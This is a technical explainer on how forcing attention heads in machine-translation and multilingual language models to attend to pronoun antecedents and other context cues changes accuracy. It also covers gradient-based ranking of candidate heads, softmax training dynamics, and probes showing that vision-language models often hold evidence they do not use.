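For OPUS-MT, the researchers tested each head with $C$ set to 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99. Accuracy mostly rose or fell steadily with $C$, so for NLLB-200 they tested only 0.01 and 0.99. We would expect a steady change from the algebra above, because the change in the head's output is proportional to $C - S$. The tests still take considerable computation. OPUS-MT has 48 heads in each of its three kinds of attention, which makes 240 combinations of head and relation, so testing five values of $C$ takes 1,200 passes through the test set.

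They also recorded each head's average attention to each relation, and the correlation between its attention on an example and whether the model got that example right. The correlation only partly predicted the effect of forcing. Some heads with a low correlation had a large effect on accuracy when forced.

In a further test, they disabled each head at the pronoun's position by making it spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The results matched those for $C = 0.01$ but were less detailed. Disabling a cross-attention head removes its attention to both the English pronoun and the English antecedent, so the experimenter can't tell which one the model needed.

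### Six types of head

Mąka and colleagues sorted the heads into types by whether they attend to a relation and how accuracy changes when they are forced to attend to it. Each type describes a head with respect to one relation.

| Type | Attends? | Accuracy at C = 0.01 | Accuracy at C = 0.99 | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | The head has no role in this relation |
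| Attending and fully responsive | Yes | Falls | Rises | The head helps and could help more |
| Attending and negatively responsive | Yes | Falls | No gain | The head already helps as much as it can |
| Attending and positively responsive | Yes | No loss | Rises | The head attends too weakly on some examples, and other heads support the ones the model gets right |
| Attending and non-responsive | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | The head serves some other task |
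| Non-attending and positively responsive | No | No loss | Rises | The head is underutilised |

Two attention levels, two possible results at $C = 0.01$ and two at $C = 0.99$ would make eight types. The two missing types are heads that do not attend but whose model performs worse at $C = 0.01$. Such heads should be rare, since forcing a score of 0.03 down to 0.01 hardly changes anything. They could still exist, because a head with a low average score could attend strongly on a few examples where the model depends on it.

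The suggested explanations are less certain than the responses. In particular, a non-responsive head may be redundant rather than busy with another task.

### Which heads responded in OPUS-MT

Each head is named by its attention module (e for the encoder, c for cross-attention, d for the decoder's attention to its own text), layer and head number. The most responsive head in OPUS-MT was d-6-4, in the last decoder layer. The table shows how many percentage points four heads added to the accuracy of each version at $C = 0.99$.

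| Head | The German pronoun attends to | No context | One sentence | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-6-4 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | +5.71 | +5.18 | +7.20 |
| d-6-6 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | +3.21 | +2.83 | +3.60 |
| d-6-7 | German antecedent, as input | +3.00 | +2.89 | +3.64 |
| c-5-1 | English pronoun | +2.75 | +2.43 | +2.56 |

With three sentences of context, forcing head d-6-4 to attend raised accuracy from 79.08 to 86.28 per cent. Changing this one head's attention at one position in the text removed about a third of the model's errors.

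Yet d-6-4 is not strictly an underutilised head, because it already attends to the antecedent. Forcing its attention down to 0.01 lowered the models' scores by more than 10 points, so it is fully responsive, like head D in the earlier invented table. Its attention also correlated most strongly with correct answers, above 0.3 in all three versions. This suggests why a head that already attends can still improve. Its average may combine examples where it attends strongly and the model is usually right with examples where it attends weakly and the model is more often wrong, and forcing changes the weak examples most.

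Underutilised heads gave smaller gains, so a search restricted to them would have missed the largest improvement in the model. Head e-2-8, in the encoder, does not attend from the English pronoun to the English antecedent, but forcing it to do so raised accuracy by up to 2 points. Head c-5-8 attends only weakly to the English antecedent when the model predicts the German pronoun, and forcing it to attend also improved accuracy.

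Gains of this size are unlikely to be chance in the context-aware models. With 12,000 examples and an accuracy near 78 per cent, the standard error is about 0.4 points. The sentence-level model was tested on only 2,400 examples, so its standard error is about 0.8 points. A gain of 2 points for one head out of 240 combinations would be weaker evidence in that model, although testing the same examples before and after forcing reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

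The gain from d-6-4 was larger with three sentences of context than with one, perhaps partly because the longer context includes 2,083 more antecedents. If all of the improvement came from examples whose antecedent was in the context, the gain on those examples was about 6.6 points with one sentence and 7.5 with three, so the additional antecedents would not fully explain the difference.

Many heads attended without affecting accuracy. Six cross-attention heads attend strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, but forcing them to attend affected accuracy only for c-5-1 and, to a lesser extent, c-5-2. Attending to "it" helps even though the word has no gender, presumably because the encoder has already added information about the antecedent to its vector, which c-5-1 then passes to the decoder.

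Only one encoder head, e-6-1, attends strongly from the English pronoun to its antecedent. When the researchers forced this attention to 0.01, all three versions of the model lost accuracy. Forcing it to 0.99 improved accuracy only in the version with three sentences of context, by 1.6 points. The head is therefore fully responsive in that version and negatively responsive in the other two.

### NLLB-200 in German and French

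NLLB-200 has more heads, but the pattern in German was similar. The most responsive heads were again in the decoder, in layers 8 to 10 of 12. Head d-10-3 attends moderately to the position where the model predicts the antecedent, and forcing it to attend there added almost 3 points. The clearest underutilised head was d-10-6, which does not attend to the antecedent. Forcing it to do so added 2 points in the sentence-level model and 3 in the context-aware one. Forcing another underutilised head, d-9-10, added about 2 points in both.

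The results for head d-9-12 suggest that its gains do not come only from removing attention elsewhere. The head attends to the antecedent at both positions. Forcing it onto the prediction position added 3 points, and forcing it onto the input position added less. In both cases the head puts 99 per cent of its attention on one noun, so it loses nearly the same information from the rest of the text. The difference in accuracy must therefore come mainly from what the head reads at the two positions. Part of each gain may still come from removing a harmful contribution, but that is a poor explanation of the whole effect.

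Most decoder heads in the study specialise in one of the two positions, and only a few can use both. The prediction position can provide gender information before the noun is in the input, because the model has largely determined the noun by its upper layers. The input there is also often an article such as "eine", which is itself feminine. Forced attention alone can't show whether a head that attends there picks up the gender from the article, from the predicted noun, or from both.

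Mąka and colleagues suggest that the useful heads are so late in the decoder because a head can only locate a pronoun's antecedent once the model has begun to predict a pronoun, which happens near the output. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it.

The responses were weaker in French. The context-aware model was already right on 91.89 per cent of the examples, which left about 8 per cent to correct, compared with 22 per cent in German. Four encoder heads attend from the English pronoun to the English antecedent, more than in German, and none of them responded to forcing. Four cross-attention heads that attend to the English pronoun did not respond either.

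Several heads, including d-9-12 and d-8-5, behaved the same way in both languages, but others changed type. In German, head d-9-9 attends to the antecedent as input. It had the highest correlation with correct answers of any head in the model, and accuracy fell when the researchers reduced its attention. In French it also attends to the antecedent, but forcing its attention had no effect. Head d-10-3 attends moderately to the antecedent's prediction position in German. It does not attend there in French, but the model improved when the researchers forced the head to do so. An engineer trying to improve French pronouns therefore could not simply reuse the list of heads from German.

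### Forcing two heads at once

If two heads each improve accuracy, they may correct the same examples or different ones. To find out, Mąka and colleagues took the heads with the largest gains (eight in OPUS-MT, and in NLLB-200 seven for German and five for French) and forced them to 0.99 in pairs, each on the relation to which it had responded. They calculated the overlap as

$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain from both heads together}}{\text{sum of their separate gains}}.$$

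If one head adds 3 points, another adds 2, and both together add 4.2, the overlap is 16 per cent. Zero overlap would mean that the gains add up fully. If two heads with equal gains corrected exactly the same examples, the overlap would be 50 per cent.

The overlap was typically below 20 per cent in German for both models, and it ranged from 15 to 26 per cent in French. Some overlap is expected even from heads that work independently. In the OPUS-MT version with one sentence of context, the gains from d-6-4 and d-6-7 equal 24 and 13 per cent of the model's errors. If each head corrected errors regardless of which ones the other corrected, their overlap would be 8 to 9 per cent. The measured values are often not far above that, so the heads seem to contribute mostly different improvements.

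Mąka and colleagues conclude that redundancy among these heads is limited and that improving several together could produce a better model. This holds for the heads they selected, which had each responded when tested alone, but it is little evidence about the many heads that attend without effect, where redundancy is a more likely explanation. We also cannot add up the gains of all eight OPUS-MT heads, because small overlaps between pairs accumulate and the model has a limited number of errors to correct.

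### How far the gains apply to real translation

The experimenters knew where the antecedent was in every example, but a translation system has to find it, which is often the difficult part. In "The bat flew against the window. It broke", the pronoun could refer to the bat ("Fledermaus") or the window ("Fenster", which is neuter). Forcing a head to attend to "Fenster" strengthens its attention but also gives the model the correct antecedent. Some of the 5 to 7 points from d-6-4 may come from this extra information. The figure therefore estimates how much the head could help if it always found the antecedent. Only head tuning, which trains the head's own queries and keys, can show how much of that gain the model can achieve unaided.

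The tests supply a correct translation as context, which matters especially here because the heads with the largest effects all attend to the German context. If the model itself had wrongly translated the animal as "Schläger", the word for a baseball bat, stronger attention to that noun would lead it to "er", which agrees with the noun but is also wrong.

The training procedure may have affected the results too. The models first learned to translate single sentences and then trained only briefly with context. The best version of OPUS-MT with one sentence of context came after two passes through the training data, and the best versions of the other two came after one. Mąka and colleagues acknowledge that heads might behave differently in a model trained with context from the start. A model given more training with context might also have learned to use some of the neglected heads by itself.

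Finally, the study covers one kind of ambiguity in two language pairs, with models that are small by current standards. Testing every head takes much more computation as models grow. NLLB-200 already has 960 combinations of head and relation, and each requires a full pass through the test set for every value of $C$. In 2026 Maka and colleagues extended the analysis to larger models and more kinds of ambiguity by using gradients to select the heads worth forcing.

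## Finding candidate heads with gradients

Forced attention directly tests one head and one relation at a time, so a researcher has to repeat it for every combination. EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual language model with nine billion parameters, has 1,344 heads. With the ten relations defined for such models, there are 13,440 head-relation pairs, and each needs a full run through the test set. One run through the German pronoun test takes 26 minutes on an H100, a GPU built for data centres. Testing every pair would take 5,824 hours, or about eight months on a single GPU, and would cover only one kind of ambiguity in one language.

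Maka and colleagues avoid most of this work by first estimating the effect of extra attention with a gradient, which measures how much a small change in one number would change another. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can produce the gradient for every attention score in the model in a single backward pass. They can therefore rank all the pairs by going through the test set once, then run the forced-attention test only on the top-ranked pairs.

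### From wrong pronouns to a ranked list

The model first processes the correct and altered translations, as in contrastive evaluation. This time only the probability $p$ of the pronoun itself matters, not that of the whole sentence. (If the word consists of several tokens, the lowest of their probabilities counts.) These probabilities go into the token-level max-margin loss:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \mu - p_{\text{correct}} + \max_i\, p_{\text{wrong},i}\Big).$$

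The margin $\mu$ is the lead the correct word must have before the loss falls to zero. Maka and colleagues set it to 0. If the model gives "Sie" a probability of 0.30, "Er" 0.10 and "Es" 0.45, the loss is 0.15. If it gives "Sie" 0.50 and "Es" 0.40, the loss is 0 and so is every gradient. The ranking therefore depends only on the examples the model gets wrong, which are the ones where accuracy can improve.

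Backpropagation then yields the gradient of this loss with respect to each attention score $S_{ij}$ in the run on the correct version. The model's weights stay as they are. If the gradient for the score from the pronoun to "Fledermaus" is −0.5, raising that score by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.05. For a relation $X \to Y$, the researchers combine the gradients from all examples $d$ in the test set $D$:

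$$G = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D}\; \max_{i \in X_d,\, j \in Y_d} \left(-\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial S_{ij}}\right).$$

The minus sign makes $G$ large when more attention would reduce the loss. The formula takes the maximum over token pairs because a noun may consist of several tokens, and attending to any one of them is enough to locate the noun. Taking the maximum may slightly favour relations between longer words, since the largest of several noisy values tends to be high.

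The researchers sort the pairs by $G$ and force the top ones to $C = 0.99$. The gradient on an attention score reflects how the token's value would affect the answer and does not depend on the score's current size. A head that gives the antecedent 1 per cent of its attention can therefore rank as high as one that gives it half, so the method can find underutilised heads.

### How good the ranking is

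To check the ranking, Maka and colleagues also tested every pair in EuroLLM 1.7B on the German pronouns, with five preceding sentences as context. They counted a pair as helpful if forcing it raised accuracy by more than 0.8 points, the 99 per cent confidence interval around the unmodified model's accuracy of 84.8 per cent.

They then measured the average precision of the ranking. To calculate it, they went down the list, recorded at each helpful pair the share of pairs so far that were helpful, and averaged these shares. A list with all the helpful pairs at the top scores 1, and a random order scores roughly the share of helpful pairs among all pairs. The researchers compared seven losses. The losses called "contrast" below compare the right version with the strongest wrong one on every example, while the "max-margin" losses do so only where the model is wrong.

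| Loss | Average precision, EuroLLM 1.7B |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct word | 0.005 |
| Contrast, whole sentence, log-probabilities | 0.385 |
| Contrast, ambiguous word, probabilities | 0.423 |
| Contrast, ambiguous word, log-probabilities | 0.444 |
| Max-margin, whole sentence, log-probabilities | 0.459 |
| Max-margin, ambiguous word, log-probabilities | 0.485 |
| Max-margin, ambiguous word, probabilities | 0.536 |

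Log-likelihood, the usual training loss for language models, was almost useless here. A likely reason is that the probability of "Sie" can rise at the expense of any other token, including ones that are not pronouns. A head that only signalled that a pronoun comes next could then rank highly without helping to separate "Sie" from "Es". The results for omitted verbs fit this explanation. Log-likelihood scored 0.356 on that test with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The wrong versions in that test contain other verbs, so raising the probability of the right verb over all other tokens is much the same as raising it over the alternatives.

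Most of the improvement in the table comes from comparing the right word with the wrong ones. Restricting the loss to wrong answers adds 0.04 to 0.11. A contrast loss beat the max-margin loss on word probabilities when EuroLLM 1.7B had only one sentence of context (0.591 against 0.571) and on Qwen's omitted verbs (0.517 against 0.483). Even in those settings, the max-margin ranking placed every helpful pair in the top 1 per cent.

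Maka and colleagues therefore chose to test the top 3 per cent, which leaves some room for error.

| Model | Heads | Head-relation pairs | Pairs tested after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 104 | 1,040 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3,360 | 100 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 384 | 3,840 | 120 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 1,344 | 13,440 | 400 |

Using gradients to find candidate heads reduces the German pronoun test for EuroLLM 9B from 5,824 GPU hours to 175, including 39 minutes to compute the gradients. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, it reduces the test from 537 hours to 21. Both reductions exceed 96 per cent, but computing gradients takes more memory. EuroLLM 9B needs 58 gigabytes, compared with 26 for an ordinary test run.

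The ranking predicts gains much better than losses. In EuroLLM 1.7B, $G$ had a correlation of 0.70 with the change in accuracy among pairs where forcing helped, but only 0.28 over all pairs. Maka and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens that lose attention. The $r$ in the earlier formula for the effect of forcing, $(C - S)(v - r)$, comes from these tokens, but the gradient on one attention score includes only $v$, as if that score could rise without any other falling. Forcing a pair with a high $G$ can therefore still lower accuracy.

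### Why one example is not enough

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change in an attention score, but forcing attention may move the score from 0.03 to 0.99. To examine how well gradients predict the effect of such large changes, Maka and colleagues forced three heads to eleven values of $C$ and computed the gradients at each. In individual examples, the gradient rose and fell as $C$ increased and sometimes changed sign, so that a little more attention would help but a lot more would hurt, or the reverse. When they combined the examples, the gradient changed steadily in one direction.

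The slope can reverse in a single example because the later layers do not respond in proportion to what the head writes, or because extra attention lowers "Es" but raises "Er" until "Er" becomes the strongest wrong answer. These reversals occur at different values of $C$ in different examples, so they partly cancel in the average. EuroLLM 1.7B gets about 1,800 of the 12,000 German examples wrong. If the standard deviation of a head's gradient across those 1,800 examples is ten times its mean, one example gives almost no information about the sign, but the standard error of the mean over all of them is only about a quarter of the mean.

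Averaging over examples can't remove an error that most of them share. If a head's benefit nearly always levels off once its score reaches 0.2, extrapolating from the average slope at 0.03 will still overestimate the gain from forcing the score to 0.99. The method therefore uses gradients only to choose candidate heads, and measures the gain by forcing attention.

### Fifty scenarios in four models

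The saving allowed Maka and colleagues to examine four kinds of ambiguity in translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian:

- Gender: which pronoun matches the antecedent
- Auxiliary: which verb an English "did" or "will" stands for
- Formality: whether "you" is familiar or polite, as in German "du" and "Sie"
- Inflection: which ending a noun needs when English has left out the verb that determines it (Polish and Russian only)

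This makes 14 tests per model. The researchers left out the six formality and inflection tests for EuroLLM 9B, leaving 50 scenarios across the four models. For most scenarios, they adapted ctxPro, a dataset for checking freely generated translations, by replacing the context-dependent word with words from other examples.

Formality and inflection produced no statistically significant gains. The dataset does not mark the context cues for these two, so the researchers could test only attention from the translated word to the English one. The findings about gains rest on the other 32 scenarios. In most of these, the researchers did not test every pair, so the ranking may have missed a helpful head. Even for German pronouns in EuroLLM 9B, they checked the ranking against only five of the ten relations.

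The same head often helped in more than one way. Head 19-8 of EuroLLM 1.7B improved German pronouns when forced to attend to the antecedent at either of its two positions, though few heads did this. Heads 20-13 and 22-13 helped with omitted verbs in all four languages. Other heads, such as 18-6 and 18-14 in EuroLLM 1.7B and 25-4 in EuroLLM 9B, responded across different relations, languages and kinds of ambiguity. Maka and colleagues call these "general-purpose" heads and suggest that their output to the residual stream has a common component useful for several tasks.

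These heads could also seem general-purpose because moving their attention to almost any other token removes something harmful. Forcing the heads to attend to unrelated tokens would test this, but, as in 2024, the researchers do not report that control.

To see how much the scenarios have in common, they selected the pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B whose gain was more than half the largest in each scenario. They also selected pairs by average attention in the same way. For omitted verbs, the languages shared many pairs in both selections. For gender, the languages shared many of the pairs selected by attention but far fewer of those selected by gain. So a head may attend from pronouns to antecedents in both German and Polish but improve the translation in only one of them.

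The gains match an earlier result about training. *You Are What You Train* (2025), by the same group, varied how many context-dependent examples the training data contained. Maka and colleagues report that learning to handle omitted verbs in one language carried over to others, but the other kinds of ambiguity transferred very little between languages, and nothing transferred from one kind of ambiguity to another. The heads that respond to forcing may therefore indicate where training in one language will help in another, but the group has not yet tested whether those are the heads that training changes.

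A head's average attention to a relation was a poor guide to the gain from forcing that attention. The correlation between average attention and the change in accuracy was 0.05 for German pronouns in both EuroLLM 1.7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In Qwen, it was also 0.05 for French pronouns and −0.10 for omitted verbs. The weak correlation is partly unavoidable, because forcing can't add much to a head that already gives the cue 90 per cent of its attention. It is also consistent with the heads described earlier that attend strongly but do not respond to forcing at any value.

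### Completing a name

Maka and colleagues also tried the method on the name-completion task from the studies of self-repair, where the sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". EuroLLM 1.7B already gets 99.9 per cent of these sentences right, which leaves accuracy almost no room to improve, so they measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 5.26. They used the contrast loss on log-probabilities because the max-margin loss with $\mu = 0$ would be zero in nearly every example.

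Pairing each of the 14 relations between the names with each of the model's 384 heads gives 5,376 pairs. The ranking had an average precision of 0.65, and its top 3 per cent contained all 37 pairs that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60.

The largest increase, more than 57 per cent, came from forcing head 20-14 to attend to the first mention of "John", the name the model should not choose. An increase of that size adds about 3 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 20.

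A head that copied whatever it attended to would have made "John" more likely. Head 20-14 may instead lower the logit of the name it attends to, as the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small do. Alternatively, an earlier head may have already added information about "Mary" to the vector at "John". This is only possible when "Mary" comes first, since a token's vector contains nothing from later tokens. The test mixed sentences in both orders, so separate results for each order would help to decide between these explanations.

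A search that allowed only the correct answer as the context cue would have missed this pair. Similarly, the logit difference rose when head 20-12 attended to "John" at any of four positions or to "Mary" at one position. However, the model already gave the right answer almost every time, so forcing head 20-14 strengthened the model's preference but could correct very few errors.

### Why training had not already redirected these heads

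Training may not move a head's attention to a pronoun's antecedent, even if attending there would help the model choose pronouns better. The mathematics of the softmax suggests one reason. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental finding about translation models.

Training does not adjust attention scores directly. It adjusts the query and key matrices, which affect the loss through the pre-softmax scores $H$. For one head processing one token, let $S_j$ and $H_j$ be the two scores for token $j$, and let $b_j = -\partial L/\partial S_j$ be the benefit of token $j$, meaning how much the loss would fall per unit of extra attention to it. Raising $H_j$ raises $S_j$ at the rate $S_j(1 - S_j)$ and lowers every other score $S_k$ at the rate $S_j S_k$. Adding up the effects gives

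$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial H_j} = b_j S_j (1 - S_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} b_k S_j S_k = S_j\Big(b_j - \sum_k S_k b_k\Big).$$

The training signal on a pre-softmax score is therefore the attention score times the difference between the token's benefit and the head's average benefit. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula, and *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) proves it independently. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the formula has the form of a reinforcement learning update rule in which an option gains weight if it does better than the average under the current choices.

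The average includes token $j$ itself. If $\bar b$ is the average benefit of the other tokens, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention, the formula becomes

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial H_j} = S_j (1 - S_j)(b_j - \bar b).$$

The last factor is the advantage of the cue over the tokens it would displace. The table holds this advantage fixed and compares the training signal with how much attention to the cue would rise if it were forced to 0.99.

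| Present attention to the cue | Signal per unit of advantage | Rise when forced to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A head that gives the cue 1 per cent of its attention has twice as much to gain as a head that gives it 50 per cent, but its gradient signal is only one twenty-fifth as large.

The delay can be even greater than this ratio implies. Suppose training adjusts only the cue's pre-softmax score, in proportion to the signal, and the advantage stays constant. Integrating the formula shows that the cue's attention takes about eight times as long to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 as from 0.1 to 0.5. The rise from 0.01 to 0.02 takes nearly half of the longer period.

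The signal can also be small because the advantage is small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that if other tokens would supply the same information, the gradient on a pre-softmax score can almost vanish even when the gradient on the attention score is large. In the exchange about the locked door, if a head already attends to the "sie" in the middle sentence, moving its attention to "Tür" would help little.

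The values learn slowly too. Agarwal and colleagues show that a token's value vector changes in proportion to the attention it receives. This creates a feedback loop in which helpful tokens receive more attention and their values then adapt to the tokens attending to them. A head that rarely attends to antecedents therefore gets little training in what to write from them. If forcing such a head to attend to antecedents supplies useful information, the head must have learned to write that information mostly from other tokens or for other tasks. This is possible because the head uses one value matrix for every token, which would also explain how a head can become general-purpose.

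### Evidence from small models

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model learns to attend to one relevant token among many. The paper's simplest model sees a sequence of $T$ random vectors, and the right answer depends only on the last one. The model has to learn both which position matters and what to compute from the vector there. It starts with even attention, so the relevant token has a score of $1/T$. The equation for how attention changes contains the same factor, $S(1-S)$, as the derivation above.

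The loss hardly moved at first and then dropped suddenly. At the start, the model can't compute anything useful from the relevant token, so attending to it doesn't help. The output weights have to improve first, and they do so slowly because the token gets so little attention. Once they have improved, attention and output weights reinforce each other. The length of the initial plateau was almost exactly proportional to the sequence length $T$. If the relevant token appeared several times in the sequence, the plateau was proportionally shorter.

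The pattern held in a more realistic setting, a transformer with two layers of four heads. The relevant tokens were marked and changed position. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and including four copies of the relevant token shortened it by about two thirds. Training was much slower with plain gradient descent than with Adam, the usual choice for transformers, which rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients.

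This is good evidence that low initial attention delays learning, but three differences limit how far it applies to translation models. An underutilised head in a translation model already has useful values, so the slow first phase is over. Zucchet and colleagues' models also started with even attention, not with heads that had learned to attend elsewhere. Finally, Adam rescales each weight's updates, so it can compensate for a weak signal when all of that weight's gradients are small. It helps less if the same query and key matrices also receive strong signals from other tasks, because those determine the rescaling.

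The derivation explains neglected heads such as the invented head C, but not the largest gain in the 2024 experiments, which came from OPUS-MT's head d-6-4. That head already attends to the antecedent, so its average signal should be strong. Its signal might still be weak on the examples where it attends too little, but the averages do not show this.

### Rare examples and heads with several jobs

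Rare training examples could explain both types of head. Few sentences contain a word that depends on an earlier sentence, and in many of those the model already chooses correctly. This effect multiplies with the one in the derivation. Suppose a head gives the antecedent 1 per cent of its attention, and one sentence in a hundred needs it. The average signal is then about 2,500 times weaker than for a token that receives half the head's attention and is needed in every sentence, assuming both tokens have the same advantage.

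The gradient of the ordinary training loss (log-likelihood) hardly distinguished the heads that would improve pronouns, even on a test set made up entirely of ambiguous pronouns, and ordinary text contains far fewer of them. These heads may still have received a useful signal, but they ranked low because the signals on many other heads were larger. In *You Are What You Train*, practice with one kind of ambiguity did not help with another, which suggests that a model has to see enough examples of each kind.

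A head may also be unable to handle a new relation without getting worse at something else, because it uses one query matrix and one key matrix for everything it does. By the end of training, the gradients from its various tasks roughly cancel, so a gradient that would increase attention to the antecedent may be offset by gradients from other tasks.

Some attention heads do several jobs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the same head also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as "1776". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku check whether a banana is yellow also help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23.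 Kamath and colleagues do not expect a head's role on one prompt to be its only role.

But a head can have several jobs that don't conflict. The three behaviours of the line-width head formed separate clusters in its queries and keys, so training might be able to change one without affecting the others. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. In the tuning experiments discussed later, redirecting a single head barely changed general translation quality, which is more direct evidence. Conflict between jobs is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the heads in those experiments, though it may matter more for other heads.

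Maka and colleagues leave open whether responsive heads attend more as training continues. Tracking the same heads through training runs with different shares of ambiguous examples could separate the explanations. If rarity is the main obstacle, a head's attention to the antecedent should rise faster when the share is larger. If low initial attention is the obstacle, the head's attention should keep rising after it has been forced to attend for a short period. If the head's other functions are the obstacle, its attention should fall again once the forcing stops.

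## When the evidence is inside the model but the answer is wrong

Attending more to a token can help only if that token's vector contains the information the model needs. Suppose a model translating into German uses "er" for a bat, although "Fledermaus" is feminine and the pronoun should be "sie". The vector for "Fledermaus" may lack the noun's gender, so no head could read it there. The vector may contain the gender, but no head carries it to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. Or the gender may reach that position, but a stronger signal for "er" outweighs it.

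Researchers use probes to tell these cases apart. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's vectors, while the model stays unchanged. One probe could predict the gender from the vector of "Fledermaus", and another from the vector at the pronoun's position.

| Fault | Probe at the noun | Probe at the pronoun's position | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
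| Gender missing | Fails | Fails | Better processing of the noun, or a clearer text |
| Gender left behind | Succeeds | Fails | More attention to the noun, or a change in what heads write |
| Gender outweighed | Succeeds | Succeeds | A stronger push from the gender, or a weaker one from its competitors |

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. Much of the recent evidence comes from models that process images, since people can mark exactly which part of a picture contains the answer.

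### Attention on the right region before a wrong answer

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which enter a language model as tokens alongside the question. Heads attend to these image tokens as they do to words, so researchers can measure how much attention each patch receives.

*Seeing but Not Believing* compares models' attention to an image before right and wrong answers, using questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention. From about layer 16, attention concentrated on small regions that matched the marked evidence. The deeper layers of several model families attended far more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

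In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in four models that read documents as images of pages, which takes fewer tokens than reading them as text. The questions came from HotpotQA, which mixes two relevant paragraphs with eight irrelevant ones. In the first half of the layers, image patches with and without evidence received about equal attention. From the middle layers through the last, patches with evidence received much more, even on questions that the model got wrong. The difference was slightly smaller before wrong answers than before right ones, most visibly in two related GLM models.

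These results make it unlikely that the models usually fail by attending to the wrong part of the image. They do not show that the models encoded the evidence correctly, because a head can put all its attention on a patch whose vector does not distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Both groups of researchers then tried to correct the errors by editing the image. Zeng and colleagues redrew each page with the evidence in letters 1.5 times as large and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 31.5 to 47.9 per cent. About 32 per cent of the wrong answers became right, and 17 per cent of the right answers became wrong. The researchers conclude that the model's difficulty lies largely in using evidence it has already located.

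But larger letters are also easier to read, so the new page may have given the model information that its vectors lacked. Other results in the same study fit this explanation. A version of the method that enlarges the words the model attends to most raised the F1 score by 6.8 points on clean pages and by 17.6 points on blurred ones. A method that uses brightness instead of size to emphasise the attended regions raised F1 only from 39.7 to 40.5, compared with 46.9 for enlargement. Zeng and colleagues explain the small gain from brightness differently, saying that such methods make the surrounding text harder to read.

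The brightness method, from *Seeing but Not Believing*, darkens the parts of an image that the deep layers attend to least, then puts the question to the model again. It raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across eight models on four sets of questions about documents and text in photographs. Instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence changed accuracy by less than one point. For the four LLaVA and InternVL models, however, the researchers used a Qwen model to edit the images. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for a LLaVA model, so it does little to show whether LLaVA's own attention had found the evidence.

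### Reading the evidence with a probe

Veikherman and colleagues examined the image vectors directly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" about objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed the possible answers, which were 11 colours, 15 materials or five shapes. The dataset records where each object is, so the researchers knew which image tokens covered it.

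The VELens probe uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as if processing had stopped there, and so ranks the whole vocabulary. For each image token on a red traffic light, the probe finds the best rank of "red" and calculates the fraction of competing colour tokens that rank lower. There are 40 competitors, four spellings for each of ten other colours, so if "red" outranks 36 of them, the image token scores 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the object to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses those numbers to classify the evidence as present or absent. A second probe tests whether the model's vectors or attention locate the object. The evidence counts as present only if both probes succeed.

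In both models, the image tokens come before the question, so their vectors contain no information about it. The colour probe can therefore read only what the model extracted from the picture.

To test the probes, Veikherman and colleagues measured how often they scored a true attribute higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination reached 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. Attention located the object very well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96 at telling its region from the rest of the image, but was much worse at identifying the attribute, scoring between 0.69 and 0.83. The attention studies could not close this gap, because a model can find the traffic light without its attention showing whether the model also contains information about the colour.

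When the models answered wrongly, the probes still found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of cases for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen. Veikherman and colleagues use these figures to estimate how often a model errs because it fails to use information rather than because it fails to extract it from the image.

The scoring rule may make these estimates too high. In the example above, "red" would still score 0.9 if all four spellings of "green" ranked above it, so the probe can detect the right colour in a vector that supports the wrong colour more strongly. Some errors may also be disagreements over labels. The researchers merged similar descriptions and put "off white" under grey, so a model that calls an off-white wall white is marked wrong.

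### Bounding the share of unused evidence

A probe produces both false positives and false negatives, and there is no direct way to check its output when the model answers wrongly, because nobody knows whether the evidence was really in the vectors. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived bounds from how the probe responds to edited images. They weakened the evidence by adding noise to the object and strengthened it by blurring everything else.

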